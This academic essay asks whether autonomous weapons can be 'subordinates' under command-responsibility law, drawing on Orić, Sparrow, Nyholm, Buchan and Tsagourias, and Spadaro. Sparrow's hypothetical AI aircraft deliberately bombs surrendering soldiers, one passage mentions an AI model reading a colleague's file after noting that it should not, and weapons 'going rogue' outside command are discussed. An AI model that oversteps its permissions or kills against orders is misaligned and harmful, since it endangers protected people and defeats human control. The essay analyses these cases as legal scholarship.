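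This fits with Meloni's earlier argument in *Command Responsibility* (2007) that courts should treat the different forms of the doctrine separately, since a superior who failed to prevent a crime is in a different position from one who only failed to punish it. She worried that courts would otherwise convict superiors of other people's offences without enough regard for the superiors' own fault.

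The disagreement with Mettraux may be smaller than it looks. The soldier who heard voices intended to kill and knew what he was doing, so on the usual understanding every element of the crime is present and he also has an excuse. Mettraux could accept that the captain is liable. It would be different if the soldier had mistaken the farmer for a scarecrow, because the crime would then lack its mental element. Meloni's rule doesn't clearly cover that case either, because a missing element is not an excuse. The two views conflict more sharply if *mens rea* includes blameworthiness, as Spadaro thinks, since any excuse would then remove an element of the crime.

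Meloni's view seems better suited to the duty to prevent. The captain has to act when he hears about the voices, before anyone has been shot and long before a psychiatrist examines the soldier. It would be odd if his liability for the same neglect depended on the psychiatrist's report. However, command responsibility already holds people liable for crimes they did not commit, and convicting a captain in connection with a murder of which nobody is guilty would extend it further. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on Meloni's argument when they propose that a weapon can be a subordinate, but an excused soldier, unlike a weapon, has usually formed an intention.

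### The acquittal of Naser Orić

The main ruling on the subordinate's guilt is *Prosecutor v. Naser Orić* (2008), a judgment by the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Orić commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica while Serb forces besieged the town. In 1992 and 1993, guards and outsiders abused Serb detainees at the police station and a nearby building, and beat several to death. In 2006 a trial chamber convicted Orić as a superior for failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment. It sentenced him to two years in prison. Meloni notes that the prosecutor had asked for eighteen.

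The trial judges had not found that the attackers were Orić's subordinates. The only subordinate they connected with the crimes was Atif Krdžić, who commanded the military police, who were detaining the victims. They called him responsible without saying what crime he had committed, so the appeal judges examined the possibilities.

- Krdžić could not be liable as the guards' superior, because the trial judges had not found that he controlled them.
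- He had not committed the crimes himself by omission, which would have required more concrete influence over events.
- He had not encouraged the attackers by standing by, since he stayed away from the detention buildings.
- He might have aided them by neglecting his duty to protect the prisoners. But his neglect would have had to make a substantial difference, and he would have had to know that it helped. The trial judges had found only that his absence coincided with more killings.

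The ICTY therefore reversed the convictions. It held that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a subordinate was criminally responsible, that the superior had control over the subordinate, that the superior knew or had reason to know of the *subordinate's* criminal conduct, and that the superior failed to act. Evidence that Orić knew somebody was beating prisoners was not enough by itself, though in some cases a court could infer from such knowledge that a superior also knew of his subordinate's conduct. According to the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Naser Orić* (2008), the judges had no doubt that grave crimes had taken place. They ordered no retrial because neither side wanted one and the prosecutors could not point to evidence that would fill the gaps.

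Krdžić was never a defendant before the tribunal, and the appeal judges did not object to that. It seems that a court can establish a subordinate's guilt while trying the superior. The International Criminal Court could then decide whether the fourteen-year-olds committed murder, even though it has no power to try them for it.

Taken literally, the ruling is even stricter than Mettraux, because an excused soldier is not criminally responsible even if every element of the crime is present. But the appeal was decided on the lack of findings about what Krdžić had done and known, and nobody claimed that he was insane or under duress. The judgment is strong authority that a court must identify a subordinate's crime, but much weaker on whether an excuse for the subordinate also protects the superior. It interprets the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, so it does not bind the International Criminal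 Court.

### Committing a crime through another person

Suppose a militia leader gives a five-year-old a parcel to carry into a market and then detonates the bomb inside it. The child has clearly committed no crime, but the leader is himself guilty of murder, because Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute also covers crimes committed through blameless people. Lawyers call this indirect perpetration. Spadaro distinguishes it from superior responsibility on the ground that the perpetrator uses the other person as a tool.

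If the same boy is still with the militia at fourteen and shoots a villager, he may have become a subordinate in the sense of Article 28. The same leader may have exactly as much control over him as before, but the boy now understands what he is doing and can see a reason not to do it. The killing is therefore his own act as well as something his leader should have stopped. The rule-breaking condition explains this difference well, but effective control does not, since the leader's control over the boy at five was, if anything, more complete.

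A commander who carelessly leaves grenades where five-year-olds can pick them up lacks the intent that indirect perpetration generally requires. If one of the children throws a grenade into a house, Article 25(3)(a) does not cover the commander, and neither does Article 28 if the child was too young to commit a crime. National laws on negligent killing might, and he may separately be guilty of using child soldiers. The captain whose soldier mistook a farmer for a scarecrow is in a similar position, except that he could not be charged with using child soldiers. Even when everyone involved is human, then, the condition that the subordinate commit a crime leaves some careless commanders outside the doctrine, and prosecutors have to find another charge.

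### Dogs that disobey

A military dog can disobey, for example by holding on to a man's arm when its handler tells it to let go. The handler also has a good deal of control over the dog, since he trains it, commands it, rewards it and can take it off the battlefield. If control and the ability to disobey were enough to make something a subordinate, military dogs would be subordinates.

The law of war does not treat military dogs as soldiers, even though armies have given dogs medals. According to Crootof, the Geneva Conventions presume that only humans can belong to an armed force, and the only mention of animals in armed conflict in any treaty of international humanitarian law is a ban on booby-traps attached to animals or their carcasses. In 2014 the Taliban said that they had captured a British military dog and were not mistreating it, but the dog had no right to be treated as a prisoner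 of war and no duties as a combatant.

Dogs can learn some things that resemble rules. A trainer could probably teach a dog to stop when a man raises his hands, but the dog would respond to the gesture without understanding that the man had surrendered or that soldiers may not attack people who surrender. Nobody could explain to it that a wounded man who cannot raise his hands has the same protection. In the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks, but they practised with their own diesel tanks. Crootof reports that on the battlefield the dogs looked for the familiar smell of Soviet tanks instead of German ones, which ran on petrol. The trainers were at fault for this disaster, because the dogs were doing what they had learned.

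When a dog does harm on command, courts treat the handler as the wrongdoer. American soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq used dogs to terrify detainees in 2003 and 2004. In 2006 US Army courts-martial convicted two dog handlers, Sergeant Michael Smith and Sergeant Santos Cardona. Smith received about six months in prison for offences that included maltreating prisoners, and Cardona received 90 days of hard labour for dereliction of duty and aggravated assault. The courts convicted both men for what they themselves did with their dogs. Prosecutors did not present either man as a superior who had failed to restrain a subordinate, just as they would not have if he had threatened the detainees with a rifle.

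These cases are limited evidence about dogs as subordinates. American military law has no general offence corresponding to Article 28, so prosecutors would have had to use other charges anyway. Also, the dogs were frightening people because their handlers wanted them to. It is less clear what would happen if a dog did serious harm that nobody intended. Crootof imagines a war dog that accidentally carries an explosive under a school bus, and is unsure whether anyone would be responsible. The legal scholar Karsten Nowrot, however, has suggested that handlers would be responsible for what their animals do.

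European courts used to put animals themselves on trial, and records of more than two hundred such cases survive. In 1522 a court summoned some rats for eating and destroying barley. When they did not appear, their advocate successfully argued that they had not received adequate notice. Even if a legislature reintroduced such trials, rats would still be unable to understand a summons.

### Comparing weapons with children and dogs

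Crootof compares autonomous weapon systems with child soldiers and animals because all three can act independently and unpredictably and, in her view, none can be liable for a war crime. She thinks animals are in many ways the best analogy. Training makes animals more reliable, and armies limit their use because animals remain unpredictable, but nobody can teach them the law of armed conflict. She still rejects both analogies as guides to regulation. Bans on child soldiers exist mainly to protect children from war, and weapons don't need that protection. She rejects the animal analogy because there is almost no law on animal combatants to borrow.

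The comparison with dogs is useful even without such a law, because it separates disobedience from violation. A dog sometimes departs from its instructions without being a subordinate, so the fact that an autonomous weapon does the same does not show that it is one. The analogy is weaker in other ways. A dog has fears and appetites and may refuse to enter a burning building because it is afraid, whereas a missile has no such motive when it turns away from its target.

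The comparison with child soldiers is less convincing. Crootof describes them as sharing with weapons an inability to form the state of mind that a war crime requires, but she also reports that some national courts could convict children as young as seven. Most fourteen-year-olds have this ability, and most five-year-olds will acquire it if they survive. Crootof notes that any sanction on a child should aim at rehabilitation and a return to the community, and that holding former child soldiers accountable in the right way may help them recover. This only makes sense for someone who can come to understand what he did. A five-year-old's future ability doesn't make him a subordinate now, but it is a reason to regard his immunity as temporary. A missile doesn't mature, and replacing its software with something more capable doesn't help the old system understand its mistake.

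The computer scientist Joanna Bryson took up the same comparison in 2014, after her father asked whether instructing an autonomous weapon was so different from instructing child soldiers. In *Are robot weapons less responsible than child soldiers?*, she answered that instructing the robots of the time was more like learning to use a sophisticated car or phone than like training a person. She expected that robots might become easier to instruct, but she thought responsibility should stay with operators and commanders even then. She expected the main change, as operating a robot came to resemble commanding it, to be that commanders would have fewer scapegoats.

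This is a sensible answer to who should be responsible, and it does not require the weapon to be a subordinate. Bryson also says that soldiers are harder to blame when someone threatens them or their families, which is much like an excuse. Such soldiers understand the rule and may be brave enough to keep it. She mentions Serbian soldiers who refused to fight in Kosovo, with their parents' permission, and were killed for it.

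In a comment below the post, Bryson summarises her point: neither robots nor children should be held responsible for their actions in war. But she also allows that a relatively mature child may be better able than a robot to avoid committing war crimes. If so, that child already has some of the ability that responsibility requires, and her conclusion about children needs the qualification she gave in the post, that it depends on their age.

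## A machine that bombs surrendering soldiers: Sparrow's dilemma

Bryson wanted responsibility for robots in war to stay with operators and commanders. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), had already argued that this would be unfair to commanders once robots made enough decisions for themselves. He concluded that armies should not use such robots, because if one of them did what we would normally call a war crime, we could not justly hold anyone responsible. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which Sparrow does not cite. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning in use to take responsibility for what it does.

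Sparrow imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft did this deliberately. It had identified the men correctly, its orders were clear, and it knew the likely consequences. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten other enemy troops who were watching, or to avenge robots that the enemy had recently destroyed. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge.

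Sparrow is worried about future systems that form and revise their own beliefs and learn from experience. As a result, their makers cannot fully predict their behavior, even though it is not random. He thinks existing missiles that steer themselves to a target raise no new ethical questions.

Sparrow argues that responsibility matters because just war theory's principles about how to fight, known as *jus in bello*, presuppose people who can answer for the killing. He says that an army that kills when nobody can be held responsible treats its enemies like vermin, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, so his principle rules out only weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold individuals responsible. He objects to anti-personnel mines on similar grounds, since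 nobody decides whom a mine will kill.

### Programmer, officer and machine

Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the people who designed and programmed the aircraft only if they had been negligent. If they warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it up anyway takes on the responsibility. And if the aircraft learns, its decisions may depend more on its experience than on its original program. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, so an error does not prove that someone built it badly.

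Sparrow seems to pass over negligence too quickly. In an endnote, he explains that the aircraft's "reasons" might come from a calculation that weighs battlefield factors, and that objectives such as preserving friendly forces or damaging enemy morale could lead to the bombing. If engineers gave the aircraft these objectives and no reliable safeguard against attacking people who surrender, they were probably careless, and so were the officials who approved it.

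The officer who sent the aircraft knew that it might go wrong. Armies already hold officers responsible for this kind of risk when they order artillery fire, since shells sometimes land off target. Sparrow thinks the comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But armies want smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more often than ordinary ones, and he argues that a machine that really chooses its targets differs from an inaccurate gun. The officer's orders influence the machine's choices without determining them, and at some point it becomes unjust to punish the officer for those choices.

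The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that nobody can be guilty of a crime unless we can at least imagine punishing them for it. He suggests that we could dock a robot's wages if it earned any, and that for serious crimes we could lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. But he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move us to pity or remorse. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the machine's gears needed oil, or that it had lost the internet connection it used for playing chess. For the punishment to be real, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine if we later found out that another aircraft had dropped the bomb.

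Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. He also points out that meeting it would defeat the purpose of using robots, which armies want so that they can fight without risking their soldiers. Robots that could suffer in this way would be soldiers too, and their deaths would matter as much as human soldiers' deaths.

Suffering may be the wrong test of responsibility, however. Suppose a brain injury has left a man unable to feel any distress. If he understands that he must not kill prisoners but shoots one to steal his watch, he is surely responsible, although it would be hard to know how to punish him. A dog can suffer but does not understand that soldiers may not attack people who surrender. The ability to violate a rule seems a better test, and Sparrow comes closer to it when he says that children are not fit for punishment because they do not fully understand the moral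 side of what they do. Lawyers disagree about whether the law also requires a superior to have the power to punish a subordinate.

Sparrow argues that the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less responsible its commander seems for what it does. If it decides very little, it resembles an artillery shell, and the commander is responsible only as the user of a weapon. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, machines will decide enough to excuse their commanders but will be unable to take responsibility themselves. If so, an army that uses them will wrong either the surrendering soldiers, because nobody answers for their deaths, or an officer, because he is punished for something he could not control.

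### Why a subordinate's autonomy does not excuse the commander

Sparrow bases his argument about the officer on a general claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. But a captain can be tried because one of his privates chose, without any order, to shoot a prisoner. Command responsibility exists because soldiers choose for themselves. If they could do only what their officers told them to, the law against ordering crimes would be enough.

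Kevin Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* draws the same conclusion from the nature of war. Soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and share responsibility with the people who direct them. Schieman argues that, on Sparrow's strict account of autonomy, no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war. Sparrow himself calls the claim an oversimplification in another endnote, and allows that other people can be responsible for the circumstances in which an agent acts. He still thinks that autonomous agents' authorship of their actions prevents us from assigning those actions to anyone else.

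So the aircraft's independence does not by itself excuse its commander, but that doesn't make him guilty. Suppose the private had a spotless record and shot the prisoner without any warning, and the captain had him arrested within the hour. The captain has then done nothing wrong, but we can still blame the private.

If an aircraft replaces the private and everything else stays the same, the captain is still blameless, and there is no longer anyone else to blame. Sparrow was right that something is missing from this case, but I think he misidentified it.

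The responsibility gap arises mainly because the aircraft cannot be held responsible for the bombing, as the private can for the shooting, and much less because the aircraft acts independently of the captain.

### Responsibility for sending the machine

Several philosophers reply to Sparrow that the commander is responsible for sending the aircraft, whatever it then decides. The most careful version comes from Himmelreich (2019), who accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control and then asks what a commander controls. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order he can give that meets two conditions:

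1. If he gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose the commander orders the aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. He controls whether people in the region face the risk of a bombing, although he does not control whether the aircraft bombs this column, because in similar situations it would have bombed something else or nothing. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. Nobody would excuse the killer because he does not control which victim dies.

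The killer wants someone to die, whereas the commander does not want the aircraft to bomb prisoners, so Himmelreich adds another case. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that it is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, even if it was a good one. Himmelreich calls this being answerable. Whether the rescue commander is also to blame depends on factors such as the evidence he had and the duties of his role.

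This gives Sparrow part of what he asked for. The families of the men in the column can find out who sent the aircraft and why, but the commander cannot tell them why it bombed men who were surrendering, which is presumably what they most want to know. If the commander took every reasonable precaution, he is no more to blame than the captain who had the private arrested.

Himmelreich drops the rule-breaking condition for moral responsibility. He takes autonomous weapons to be minimal agents, which can form beliefs and make decisions but cannot be responsible, and he argues that their commanders can still be responsible. But he does not claim that the weapon commits a crime, so his argument does not make the commander liable as a superior under Article 28. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the simpler point that in almost every case some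 human is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows.

Schieman reaches a similar conclusion from a real crime. Steven Green, an American private deployed to Iraq in 2005, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. He had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had written "None other than killing Iraqis" on a form that asked about his interests. Schieman argues that Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him in a combat unit, and would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone. Schieman thinks a commander who gives a weapon tasks it cannot carry out discriminately fails in the same duty.

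That seems right about the superiors, but it doesn't fill the gap. Schieman's title refers to the soldier's share of responsibility for a killing, not the commander's. A court sentenced Green to life in prison for his share. If his superiors' blame is independent of his, as Schieman says, they would be equally to blame if a machine had done the shooting, and nobody would bear Green's share. Schieman could answer that a machine has no share because he regards it as a sophisticated tool. Then there would be no gap, but Green's case would also be less useful as a guide to machines, because Green, unlike a tool, was a murderer.

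Schieman's other example, a naval mine called Captor, fits his view better. The US Navy introduced it in the 1970s to detect the sound of Soviet submarines and fire a torpedo at them. Like any such system, it must have been liable to error. Its users were responsible for laying it when and where it was unlikely to sink a civilian ship, and we can conclude this without treating the mine as a subordinate.

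Schieman in effect accepts the rule-breaking condition, because he holds that only moral agents can share responsibility and that these weapons are not moral agents. He still uses "command responsibility" for a commander's duties regarding the weapons, but he means the general duty to make sure that killing under one's command is lawful, which is much broader than liability for a subordinate's crimes.

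### Machines in the chain of command

Other replies give the machine a place in the military hierarchy. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits how much each may decide. He thinks that if an army uses autonomous weapons as agents within this system, their creators and their military and civilian superiors are responsible for what the weapons do. In the case of the bombed column, a minister might answer for approving the aircraft, a general for the rules on where it may fly, and the captain for sending it out that morning.

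An advantage of this view is that it allows for several culprits, whereas Sparrow tends to look for one. Because he rejects his candidates one at a time, he could miss that several people each did something slightly wrong. But there may be no responsibility to divide. If the minister, the general and the captain all acted reasonably, we can use the hierarchy to identify people to question, but none of them is to blame.

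Schulzke drops the rule-breaking condition if he means that a weapon can be a subordinate merely by having a place in the chain of command. A human soldier's place in the chain limits what he does partly because he knows what his orders permit and can be punished for exceeding them. An engineer can limit a weapon too, for example by confining it to an area, but then the weapon is constrained in the way Stockfish is.

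Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes several grades of agency, which help specify what kind of agent the machine would have to be. The simplest agents pursue a goal in response to their surroundings, like a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. More advanced agents also follow rules, under a supervisor who can stop them or take over. Responsible agents can understand criticism of their actions and either defend or change what they do.

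*Instrumental Robots* explains how Nyholm builds on this to reply to Sparrow. He places current systems at the supervised grade and infers that they act together with the humans who supervise them, not alone. When one of them kills someone, he argues, we should assign responsibility as we would in any joint activity where some participants have authority over others. Nyholm also quotes the US Defense Science Board, which wrote in a 2012 report that there are no fully autonomous systems "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

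This weakens the rule-breaking condition. Nyholm's supervised agent must be able to act within rules, which a missile arguably cannot, but it need not understand why someone objects to what it did. So it could be a human's junior partner without being able to break a rule.

The supervision has to be real, however, and Sparrow gives reasons to expect that it often won't be. Air combat may become too fast for humans to approve each decision, and an enemy will try to jam the radio links that supervisors depend on. Once one army has weapons that can fight without supervision, others will want them too. If the captain has lost contact with the aircraft when it finds the column, he cannot stop it, and it is implausible to say that they are bombing the column together. He may still be responsible for letting it fly out of contact, but that is a version of Himmelreich's reply. Miller (2025), in *Lethal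 autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for prohibiting weapons without human supervision while allowing some supervised ones under restrictive conditions.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people are involved. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, grants that automated cars may not act independently of humans but argues that worries about gaps are still justified where the humans are not obviously collaborating with one another. The engineer who trained the aircraft's vision system may never have heard of the captain. Armies are better placed than car owners to deal with this because they can assign responsibilities in advance, but a contractor's engineers are usually outside the chain of command.

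### Between a weapon and a soldier

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, discusses robots as legal "quasi-agents" and relates them to agents with diminished responsibility. This suggests a status between a tool and a soldier, and weakens the rule-breaking condition by making it a matter of degree.

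Diminished responsibility makes sense for a drugged fourteen-year-old who shoots a villager, but it is less clear that a robot has any responsibility at all. A legal status between tool and soldier could help decide who pays compensation, but it would not make the robot understand the rule against killing prisoners.

Sparrow describes a middle range of his own between things with little or no autonomy, whose actions are their users' responsibility, and full moral agents, who are responsible for their own actions. Agents in this range are too independent for us to attribute their actions to anyone else but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. Sparrow puts child soldiers there, and expects machines to enter the range and stay in it.

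Fourteen-year-olds are a doubtful example, because most of them can commit murder and their commanders can be liable for it. Five-year-olds and dogs are better examples, because they can surprise the adults in charge of them but cannot violate the law of war. The same could be true of a drone that had learned to select targets from experience, if it understood the rule on surrender no better than Stockfish understands the rule against cheating. General AI models are harder to place. If the ability to break rules is what counts, the model that read a colleague's file after writing that it should not may have been at the upper edge of the range. By Sparrow's test it would still be well inside the range, because nobody has shown that such models can suffer.

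So there are probably machines that can surprise a commander but cannot violate a rule. That doesn't mean there is a responsibility gap whenever one of them kills someone. Nyholm points out that if you knowingly use dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, you are responsible for the harm, even though you could neither predict nor control it. He thinks there would be a gap only if the unpredictability came from significant autonomy in the machine. But it is hard to see why autonomy that falls short of the ability to break rules should excuse the commander. A dog is more of an agent than a randomising device, and we do not excuse its handler for that reason.

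If a machine in this range does something terrible even though everyone who built, tested, approved and sent it took proper care, there is still nobody to blame. But if the aircraft could not be guided by the rule on surrender, it did not commit the crime a human pilot would have, though people may be inclined to call this a war crime without a criminal. The deaths are closer to those from a shell that lands off target. Sparrow's example makes this hard to accept because he describes the aircraft as acting deliberately, with full knowledge and even out of revenge. If that description were literally true, and the aircraft also understood that it must not attack people who surrender, the aircraft itself would be a candidate for blame, whether or not it could suffer.

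Such cases should also be rarer than Sparrow's argument requires. He condemns a weapon only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, but if a machine often bombs surrendering soldiers, the bombings soon become predictable. After the first one, an officer who sends the same aircraft out again before anyone has found the cause knows it could happen again, and can be held responsible if it does.

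## An autonomous cyber weapon as a subordinate: the dispute in law

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It probably got in on an infected USB stick, then spread through the plant's networks until it found the particular models of Siemens controller that ran the enrichment centrifuges. It recorded normal sensor readings for a while, then made the centrifuges spin too fast for too long while showing the staff fake readings. Many centrifuges broke. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so whoever had released the worm could not contact it again.

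Buchan and Tsagourias use Stuxnet as an example of a highly autonomous cyber weapon, although nobody released it during an armed conflict. They focus mainly on weapons that also learn, and that choose targets in complex, changing surroundings. Suppose a colonel releases such a worm into the computer network of an enemy's air defences. The worm mistakes a hospital's network for part of the air-defence system and shuts it down, killing patients on ventilators. The colonel neither intended nor foresaw this, so prosecutors would struggle to convict him of committing a war crime himself. But if the law treated the worm as his subordinate, they might only need to show that he should have known what it was about to do and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

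### A weapon inside the chain of command

Buchan and Tsagourias define a system of command and control as the people, equipment, procedures and legal authority through which a commander plans operations, gives orders, monitors what happens and corrects it. A soldier makes his own decisions within the limits this system sets. They argue that an autonomous cyber weapon does too, so its relationship with its commander "resembles and replicates" the one between a commander and his soldiers. The main difference they see is that a commander controls soldiers through personal contact and military institutions, but controls the weapon by technical means.

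Being part of the system can't be enough to make something a subordinate, since the system includes material resources such as radars and lorries. Buchan and Tsagourias, who define it that way, would presumably reply that a lorry makes no decisions. But a military dog makes some, and it works under orders in the same system. So they need another feature that the worm shares with soldiers but not with dogs. The ability to break rules is an obvious candidate, but they do not rely on it.

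Buchan and Tsagourias next apply the signs of effective control listed in the *Bemba* trial. The colonel can give the worm orders, change them, supervise it, replace it and withdraw it. Whether these powers amount to effective control depends on the worm's design. Programmers can confine it to certain targets on certain networks for a limited time, and a live link can let the colonel correct its instructions or switch it off. His control is more doubtful if the worm acts within a fraction of a second, sends back more data than anyone can read, or enters a closed network. They would leave such cases to be decided on their facts. If a weapon goes "rogue", meaning that it pursues its own goal outside the framework of command, they accept that the commander has lost effective control and that command responsibility cannot arise.

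Their own example, Stuxnet, is therefore difficult for them, because its senders had none of the powers on the list once it was inside Natanz. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a commander's duty of control continues after he has released a weapon, and that a reasonable commander would not release one he could not control. That seems right, but a colonel who releases a worm he cannot recall is at fault for how he used a weapon, and we can blame him for this without supposing that he was the worm's superior.

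If the worm is a subordinate, it might have a superior besides the colonel. A programmer within the chain of command usually just helps the colonel exercise control. But if an outside programmer decides how the worm will behave in each situation, and the colonel relies on those decisions without question, Buchan and Tsagourias think both could be its commanders. They expect this to be very rare, and they don't count manufacturers or the officials who approve weapons as commanders.

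### What the colonel should have known and done

If the worm had already mistaken a civilian network for a military one in a training exercise, Buchan and Tsagourias think the colonel should have known it might do so again. The same goes for a colonel who ignores a security company's report of a defect, or fails to install an available update that would help the worm tell the two kinds of network apart. He cannot excuse himself by saying he doesn't understand software, and he must examine what the worm reports instead of trusting it automatically. But he is not liable if he investigates and reaches a reasonable conclusion that turns out to be wrong.

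Before releasing the worm, the commander should make sure that it has been properly tested and can recognise protected targets. If he later learns that it is about to attack a hospital, he must recode it or switch it off. If he can't reach the worm, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that he may have to tell the enemy that the worm is on their network.

A commander also has a duty to repress crimes, which is harder to apply to software. The *Bemba* trial judges explained "repress" with words such as "subdue", "restrain" and "hold back". Buchan and Tsagourias rely on this wording because someone can restrain a weapon without punishing it. After the attack on the hospital, the colonel could send the worm back to its programmers for repair, or withdraw it until they had fixed it. Buchan and Tsagourias would extend the duty to an officer who took over the unit after the attack, although international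 courts have so far held commanders liable only for crimes committed during their own command.

These are sensible duties, but most would apply equally to artillery. A colonel who hears that a batch of shells has been falling short onto a village must stop using the batch and have someone inspect it. Nobody would describe this as repressing a subordinate's crimes. The colonel's ability to restrain the worm therefore does not show that it is his subordinate.

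### Whether the worm commits a crime

Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies only if subordinates commit crimes, and Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways the worm might commit one.

They argue first that the weapon could have the necessary *mens rea*. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. On their account, a weapon is aware of a circumstance when it senses or recognises it, and of a consequence when its code specifies what an attack will do. But this standard is so low that a thermostat would meet it, because it senses the temperature and has a setting for what to do about it. The argument also fails in the colonel's case even if we accept this account. The worm had classified the hospital's network as a military one, so it was not aware that it was attacking a hospital. A soldier who made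 the same mistake would lack the *mens rea* for intentionally attacking a hospital.

Buchan and Tsagourias prefer a second approach, on which the *actus reus* is enough for command responsibility. They regard the worm's attack on a civilian network as wrongful in itself, whether or not anyone is to blame for it, and they give several reasons for this approach.

- A commander does not need to know who the perpetrators are, beyond their being his subordinates, or the details of what they have done.
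- He must step in before a crime is complete, and must have suspected crimes investigated before anyone has established guilt.
- Courts have applied the doctrine to inchoate crimes, which are offences such as attempts that do not require the planned harm to occur.
- A commander remains liable when his subordinate has an excuse such as mental impairment.
- They understand command responsibility as liability for the commander's neglect of duty, not for the subordinate's crime.

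The first two reasons concern what a commander must know before he has to act, not what a court must find before it convicts him. A captain who hears shots from the prisoners' compound must investigate even if he doesn't know who fired or why. If a guard was only shooting rats, there is no crime for the captain to answer for, even if he failed to investigate. The *Orić* appeal judges required proof that a subordinate was criminally responsible, though a commander need not know the subordinate's identity.

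Inchoate crimes do not help either. An attempted murder lacks part of the outward harm but still requires an intention to kill, and the worm's attack lacks the required state of mind. The last reason is more serious, but even the judges who treated command responsibility as liability for neglect tied that neglect to crimes by subordinates.

### Control over people and control over tools

Spadaro rejects the proposal at each of these steps. She argues that effective control is a relation between individuals, and cites commentators who read "forces" in Article 28 as organised armed forces and groups under responsible command. She considers the *Bemba* list largely about humans. The colonel cannot promote or discipline the worm, and it makes no sense to ask whether he represents an ideology that it shares. Buchan and Tsagourias can reply that the list is only indicative, so a relationship need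 not show every sign on it; a mercenary captain, for example, may share no ideology with his men.

Her better reply concerns the signs that do fit. An officer can replace, withdraw or redirect any weapon, and can limit where and when soldiers use it. If these powers made the worm a subordinate, they would make a howitzer one too. So the evidence Buchan and Tsagourias offer does not distinguish commanding a subordinate from using a weapon.

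Spadaro also connects effective control with responsible command, under which officers train soldiers in the law. Such training assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and can apply a general rule to a situation nobody described to them. Where training fails, the threat of punishment may still deter them. She quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, who argues that a commander can transfer authority over the use of force only to another responsible human, and must then supervise that person. If Asaro is right, the colonel kept all the authority himself and used the worm to exercise it.

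Spadaro also cites Marco Sassòli, who holds that a weapon and a human differ in kind, not degree, since only the human has legal obligations, and Tim McFarland, who argues that autonomous weapons have no physical or functional property that makes them legally different from other weapons. McFarland's argument is convincing for Stuxnet, which searched for a specified type of controller, much as a mine responds to a specified type of ship. It is less clearly true of every weapon someone might build. A system that could explain why it must not attack hospitals would have a function that no mine has, and lawyers would need to say why that made no legal difference.

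### Punishment and prosecution

If a sergeant had shut down the hospital on purpose, the colonel could discipline him or report him to prosecutors, but he can do neither with the worm. Spadaro infers that the colonel lacks effective control over the worm, because courts define effective control by a superior's ability to carry out these duties.

This goes too far, because the definition in *Bemba* refers to the ability to prevent or repress crimes *or* submit the matter to the authorities. A superior without disciplinary powers can propose a punishment to someone who has them, or pass the case on. It would be strange if a colonel who could stop the worm at any moment had no effective control over it just because he could not have it court-martialled. Still, a superior who passes a case on assumes that some court can try the suspect, and no court can try the worm. Even a fourteen-year-old,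 whom the International Criminal Court cannot try, can be tried in many national courts.

Spadaro also doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon could serve any of the usual aims of punishment, which she lists as retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation. Deactivation would incapacitate the worm, but only in the sense that unloading a rifle incapacitates the rifle. A programmer might correct the worm's model of hospital networks so that it never attacked one again. That would prevent a repeat offence as well as any prison could, but it would be a repair rather than rehabilitation, because the worm would not have come to understand that it had done wrong.

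### A missing guilty mind is not an excuse

Spadaro, like Mettraux, requires the underlying crime to be complete, including its mental element. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on Meloni's rule that a subordinate's excuse does not protect the superior. Spadaro rejects this use of the rule, arguing that excuses arise in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never form the necessary state of mind.

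She is right that the comparison fails, but probably not because excuses are rare. If a commander recruited an entire unit of psychotic men with incurable illnesses, their excuses would be neither exceptional nor temporary, and he should still answer for what they did. The comparison fails because the soldier who heard voices meant to kill the farmer, whereas the worm did nothing intentional that could be excused.

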